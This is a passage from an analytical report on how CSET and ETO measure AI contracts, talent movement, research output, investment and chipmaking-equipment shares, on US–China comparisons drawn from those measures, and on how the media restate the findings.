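- "No-code" systems let users build software entirely through visual tools. CSET found 15 contracts.

An exact search misses contracts that describe the same thing in other words. An agency might buy a "drag-and-drop application builder" without writing "no-code". Terms also change as a field develops, so a sudden rise in matches may show that a phrase became popular rather than that agencies began buying something new. Low-code contracts became common in the data only in 2020, and CSET warns that this may be an artefact of how the data was collected. It says its results "should be considered preliminary". With so few contracts,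 one large purchase can also create an apparent trend in spending.

For the second snapshot, CSET searched for AI itself and found 806 contracts that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning. They were worth $536 million since 2005, with more than half of the money spent in 2022. CSET warned that this was probably an undercount, since AI may be only one part of a contract or go unmentioned in the description. The undercount appears to be large. According to FedScoop's *Federal gov spending on AI hit $3.3B in fiscal 2022*, other Govini data, published in Stanford University's AI Index, put federal spending on AI contracts at $3.3 billion for fiscal 2022 alone, about six times what CSET's search found for the whole period.

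ECS Federal, a technology services company, had received the most AI money, with more than $78 million from four contracts. Another 827 contracts mentioned Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, but this count doesn't measure Microsoft's AI sales, because agencies also use Azure for ordinary computing and other contractors can supply it. DataRobot, a smaller AI company, had 54 contracts, all with the Department of Homeland Security or the DOD. The DOD had twice as many of these contracts as Homeland Security, but Homeland Security had spent seven times as much. The DOD was also more likely to leave out a contract's dollar amount, so the real difference in spending may be smaller.

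A newer word search has the same problem with trends. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) counted 489 new contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description between January 2022 and September 2023, and 1,743 from then to March 2026, an increase from about 24 a month to about 58. Agencies are probably buying more AI, but they and their suppliers may also be using the term more freely.

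### Counting people and tracking their movement

The workforce snapshot counts people in certain jobs in a given year, and the education snapshots count awards made in a given year. None of the workforce, education, survey or contract snapshots measures movement between countries. A larger AI workforce may reflect immigration, new graduates or people changing jobs at home. IPEDS records where students earned their degrees but not where they went afterwards, so foreign students who leave after graduating are counted the same as those who stay.

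*What is the Cyber Jobs dataset?*, a February 2024 snapshot, introduced data on cybersecurity workers drawn from LinkedIn profiles, many of which include a full job history. These histories could show moves abroad, but CSET planned to use them to study where workers were located and how they moved within the United States.

In a longer report on international movement, CSET found that roughly nine in ten international students who earn AI doctorates at American universities take jobs in the United States, and that over 80 percent stay for at least five years. Axios' *International STEM graduates stick around the U.S* (2022) reported CSET's finding that, across science and engineering, 77 percent of about 178,000 international PhD graduates from 2000 to 2015 were still in the country in early 2017. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* used the survey of 254 PhD graduates to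 ask about plans to move, which people may not carry out.

Stay rates also leave out people who trained abroad and arrived later. To measure moves in both directions, researchers have to follow the same workers across borders, as interface's *Talent In, Talent Out* did for more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals between April 2024 and September 2025.

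## US–China comparisons and their use by journalists and policymakers

Journalists and think tanks often quote CSET when they compare the United States with China. The figures they use mostly come from ETO's blog and online tools and from CSET's blog and Data Briefs, rather than from Data Snapshots. These sources count papers in different ways, and the method can determine which country ranks first.

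### Two answers about highly cited papers

In a Data Brief, CSET described a debate over whether China's many AI papers are also good. Citations are the usual measure of quality, and CSET and ETO have published conflicting results.

According to ETO's 2024 blog post *The state of global AI research*, 36 percent of highly cited AI papers from 2017 to 2022 had an author at an American organisation and 31 percent had an author at a Chinese one. China led on total output, with 25 percent of all AI papers to America's 18 percent. In a blog post on best practices for measuring research, CSET found that China had overtaken the United States in highly cited AI papers in 2016 and was also ahead for 2018–2022.

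The two analyses differ in which papers they include, how they find the AI papers among them, and which papers they rank against each other. Their periods mostly overlap, so the dates don't explain the disagreement. Both also define highly cited papers as the top 10 percent and give each country full credit for joint papers.

At the time, CSET's merged corpus still included a large Chinese-language database, but ETO counted only papers with an English title or abstract. ETO's method lowers China's total, but the effect may be smaller for highly cited papers because the corpus recorded citations to Chinese-language work less completely. CSET also usually used its less accurate keyword search to find Chinese-language AI papers, which ETO left out.

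ETO ranked AI papers against other AI papers from the same year, while CSET ranked them against papers in the same subject field. For example, a paper on recognising crop diseases in photographs might, with 40 citations, be in the top 10 percent of agricultural papers but not in the top 10 percent of AI papers.

The group of papers against which each paper is ranked may matter most. In ETO's current data, highly cited American AI papers average 153 citations and Chinese ones 115, which suggests that more of the American papers are well above the cut-off. If CSET's method has a lower cut-off for AI papers, it probably adds more Chinese papers than American ones. Comparing the two posts can't show whether the ranking group matters most, because they differ in all three respects at once.

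### Credit for joint papers

Suppose a paper has two authors at a Beijing university and one at a Boston university. Under full counting, China and the United States each get credit for one paper, so the paper counts twice in their combined total. Under fractional counting by author, China gets two-thirds of a paper and the United States one-third. CSET uses full counting because it can't observe how much each author contributed.

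Joint papers are common enough to affect the comparison. CSET reported that in 2021, papers with authors in both countries made up 28 percent of America's highly cited AI papers and about 17 percent of China's. Both percentages describe the same set of papers, so they also reveal the ratio between the two totals:

0.28 × American papers = 0.17 × Chinese papers

Chinese papers ÷ American papers = 0.28 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 1.65

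There were therefore about 165 highly cited Chinese papers for every 100 highly cited American ones. Because the two percentages are rounded, the actual number could be anywhere from about 157 to 173.

Those 100 American and 165 Chinese papers include 28 joint papers, each counted once for both countries. Giving each country half the credit for them would leave the United States with 86 papers and China with 151, a ratio of about 1.75. Excluding joint papers raises the ratio to 1.9. Full counting makes China's lead look smaller here because joint papers are a larger share of the American total.

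CSET found that much of China's gain on the United States in highly cited AI papers came from papers without international co-authors. Across all fields from 2010 to 2022, however, 33 percent of China's internationally co-authored papers were highly cited, compared with 10 percent of its other papers. This gap doesn't prove that collaboration improves research, because stronger researchers may attract foreign partners more easily.

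CSET also compared its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks countries' research in critical technologies. Both looked at highly cited papers from 2018 to 2022 in machine learning and natural language processing:

| | CSET | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of papers | Merged corpus | Web of Science |
| How it found relevant papers | Field-of-study labels | Keywords in titles and abstracts |
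| Credit for joint papers | Full counting | Fractional counting by author |
| Group for ranking citations | Papers in the same subject field | Papers found by the keyword search |
| Machine learning | United States ahead | China ahead |
| Natural language processing | United States ahead | Roughly equal |

Because the methods differ in four ways, the comparison can't show which difference changed the result. Fractional counting probably accounts for some of the change. If joint papers in machine learning follow the same pattern as in AI overall, splitting the credit for them would help China.

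CSET found China ahead in AI as a whole but behind in both of these subfields. This may be partly because it used the classifier for AI as a whole and field labels for the subfields. Another reason is that AI includes a great deal of other work. In its 2024 post, ETO put computer vision at 32 percent of AI papers and natural language processing at 11 percent, and found that Chinese researchers focus on computer vision more than Americans do.

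### The 2026 figures

In ETO's *Research Almanac* (2026), a public dashboard of English-language research, China now leads in highly cited AI papers from 2019 to 2024, with 33 percent to America's 24 percent. An American AI paper is still more likely to be highly cited, at about 16 percent (43,026 of 261,681) compared with 13 percent for a Chinese one (59,577 of 459,932).

The order of the two countries also depends on the topic. The totals for AI as a whole and for AI safety in this table are estimates, calculated by dividing a country's count by its share:

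| Topic | Articles, 2019–2024 | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | About 1.8 million | 14% | 25% |
| AI in medicine | Nearly 200,000 | 21% | 15% |
| AI safety | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% |
| Autonomy | About 23,000 | 18% | 19% |

Autonomy research covers self-driving technology and systems in which several machines work together. ETO reported in its August 2026 blog post *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* that Chinese output on the subject grew 268 percent between 2019 and 2024, while American output grew 28 percent. Each country has about 26 percent of the highly cited papers. The United States still publishes more than China on medical AI, which accounts for roughly a tenth of AI research.

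AI safety's share of AI research appears to have grown. ETO's 2024 post put it at 2 percent for 2017–2022. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a blog post from 2025, the estimate for 2018–2023 was also about 2 percent, or some 45,000 papers. The current share follows from the country figures on ETO's *AI safety* page:

- The United States has 11,829 safety papers, which is 21 percent of the total, so the total is about 56,000.
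- China has 459,932 AI papers, which is 25 percent of the total, so that total is about 1.84 million.
- Dividing 56,000 by 1.84 million gives about 3 percent.

Because the country shares are rounded, the figure could be anywhere from 2.9 to 3.2 percent. ETO uses a very broad definition of AI safety that includes security, and it warns that its classifier sometimes includes papers on other subjects. A narrower definition would give a lower share.

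Comparing the Almanac's editions can also mislead. In the 2025 post, about 13,500 safety papers (30 percent of about 45,000) had American authors. The current edition has only 11,829, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024. American safety output grew 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, so the count should have risen. Changes to ETO's data or classification must therefore explain at least part of the fall. ETO says it has improved its records of where authors work and expanded its list of research fields.

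The same changes may account for some of the fall in America's share of highly cited AI papers from 36 to 24 percent. Growth rates within a single edition are safer to use. In the current edition, China's AI output grew 119 percent between 2019 and 2024 and America's grew 35 percent, so the shift towards China is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Investment and chipmaking equipment

The United States is much further ahead in private investment. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used ETO data in *How Innovative Is China in AI?* and put investment in AI companies from 2014 to 2024 at about $605 billion in the United States and $86 billion in China. Both investment and the number of deals (59,534 to 8,194) were about seven times higher in the United States. The American lead therefore came from a larger number of deals, since the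 average deal was worth about $10 million in both countries.

The dollar totals are partly estimates. Investors typically don't disclose the amount in around 40 percent of deals, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which carries CSET's series through 2025. CSET estimates the missing amounts from comparable deals. The series covers only equity investment in privately held companies, so it leaves out grants, loans and what large technology companies spend on their own AI work.

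It may also miss much of the Chinese state's role. ITIF cites separate research that found Chinese government venture funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, more than twice ETO's total for all investment in China. That research covered more years and defined AI firms more broadly, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the seven-to-one ratio doesn't measure all of the two countries' spending on AI.

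More recent figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, show a wider gap. They put venture capital investment in AI firms in 2025 at $194 billion in the United States and $13.9 billion in China, a ratio of 14 to one. Venture capital is only part of what CSET counts, so these figures don't show that CSET's ratio has doubled.

For chipmaking equipment, CSET measures each country's share of world sales. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, a CSET blog post, gave these Chinese shares for 2025:

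| Equipment | What it does | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical planarization | Polishes wafers flat | 12.6% |
| Etch and clean | Cuts patterns into wafers and removes residue | 10.2% |
| Deposition | Adds very thin layers of material | 9.8% |
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer | 0.2% |

China's largest gain in market share in 2025 was 2.8 percentage points, in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. China lost share in every major category of equipment for assembling, testing and packaging chips.

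The earlier version of this analysis, a blog post from July 2025, explains the limits of the data. CSET calculates the shares from revenue data from TechInsights, a research firm that supplements what companies report to it with public information and its own modelling. CSET calls market share a lagging indicator and warns against using it to judge what a company's tools can do. The data also don't show where each sale took place. Export controls encourage Chinese chipmakers to buy from Chinese suppliers, so a rise in those suppliers' world share could come entirely from sales within China.

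### How the findings travel

On 3 May 2024, Axios reported that China led the United States in research in more than half of AI's "hottest fields". The story credited the finding to CSET data shared first with Axios. The technology site OODA Loop reprinted a long passage from the story.

In a companion blog post, *Red-hot topics in AI research*, ETO explained how it had chosen the leading areas. It looked for research clusters with at least 2,000 papers from the past five years and a higher proportion of recent papers than 90 percent of all clusters. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 clusters qualified, and 21 of those were about AI. If these are the fields in the Axios story, the claim is based on about 20 clusters, and a cluster on diagnosing plant diseases counts as much as one on large language models.

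This selection favours large clusters, so the country that publishes the most papers is likely to lead in many of them. The post also doesn't list the leading country in each cluster, so readers can't use it to check the Axios claim.

The passage on OODA Loop repeats ETO's growth rates and its 2 percent figure for AI safety, but omits the definition of a leading field, the exclusion of papers published only in Chinese, and the American lead in highly cited papers that ETO reported at the time. The exclusion would, if anything, understate China's lead in the number of papers. Omitting the citation result matters more, because a reader could mistake that lead for a lead in influence.

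*Inside the AI research boom* (2024), CSET's notice of the Axios story, made the claim slightly stronger by saying that China "has surpassed" the United States. That describes a change over time, whereas Axios had reported only which country was ahead.

A Chinese newspaper had made a more serious mistake in 2021. Science and Technology Daily's *CSET* (2021), an article on CSET's Data Brief about the two countries' leading roles in science, reported that the United States produced 37 percent of the world's research output and China 28 percent. It also gave 32 percent as the highest American share in any of the 25 regions into which CSET had divided science. A country's overall share can't be higher than its share in its best region, so 37 percent can't be America's share of papers.

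The figure is probably the share of research clusters in which the United States published more than any other country. Toney and Flagg of CSET invited the confusion by writing in their key findings that the United States and China together "dominate almost two-thirds of the research publication output".

The newspaper did keep the brief's main point, that the leading country depends on how finely one divides science. It reported that China led in 14 of the 25 regions and the United States in 11, even though the United States apparently led in more of the small clusters.

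Other outlets kept more of the qualifications. In April 2024, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* said that CSET used a broad definition of AI safety and that deciding which papers met it took some judgement. Bloomberg reported CSET's 2025 analysis of chipmaking equipment under a headline about China's lag in lithography. The headline was accurate, but much of the analysis was about China's gains in other equipment. CSET's notice of the Bloomberg story, *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says*, calls the analysis a "report", although CSET had published it as a blog post.

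Our World in Data, a website that republishes statistics as charts, has improved its explanation of CSET's paper counts. In October 2025, its *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described the series as covering papers in English and Chinese. By April 2026, its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) specified that the data include only papers with an English title or abstract and that coverage of Chinese research is limited. Anyone comparing charts from the two editions should first check which papers the data cover.

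Our World in Data's world and regional totals may count some papers more than once. The site calculates them from CSET's country figures, which count a joint paper once for each country involved. If it simply adds those figures, a paper with American and Chinese authors counts twice in the world total.

Of these examples, ITIF's report comes closest to policymaking. It states that its count of AI companies depends on Crunchbase's definition, labels the investment totals as estimates, and combines them with interviews and other data. It then recommends that the US government encourage private investment in AI research and development. CSET's data helped ITIF make its case, but the report doesn't show that any official acted on it.

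None of these examples uses a Data Snapshot. The snapshot on NIH funding is more closely connected to a policy debate, but through a Barron's article that its own authors at CSET wrote.
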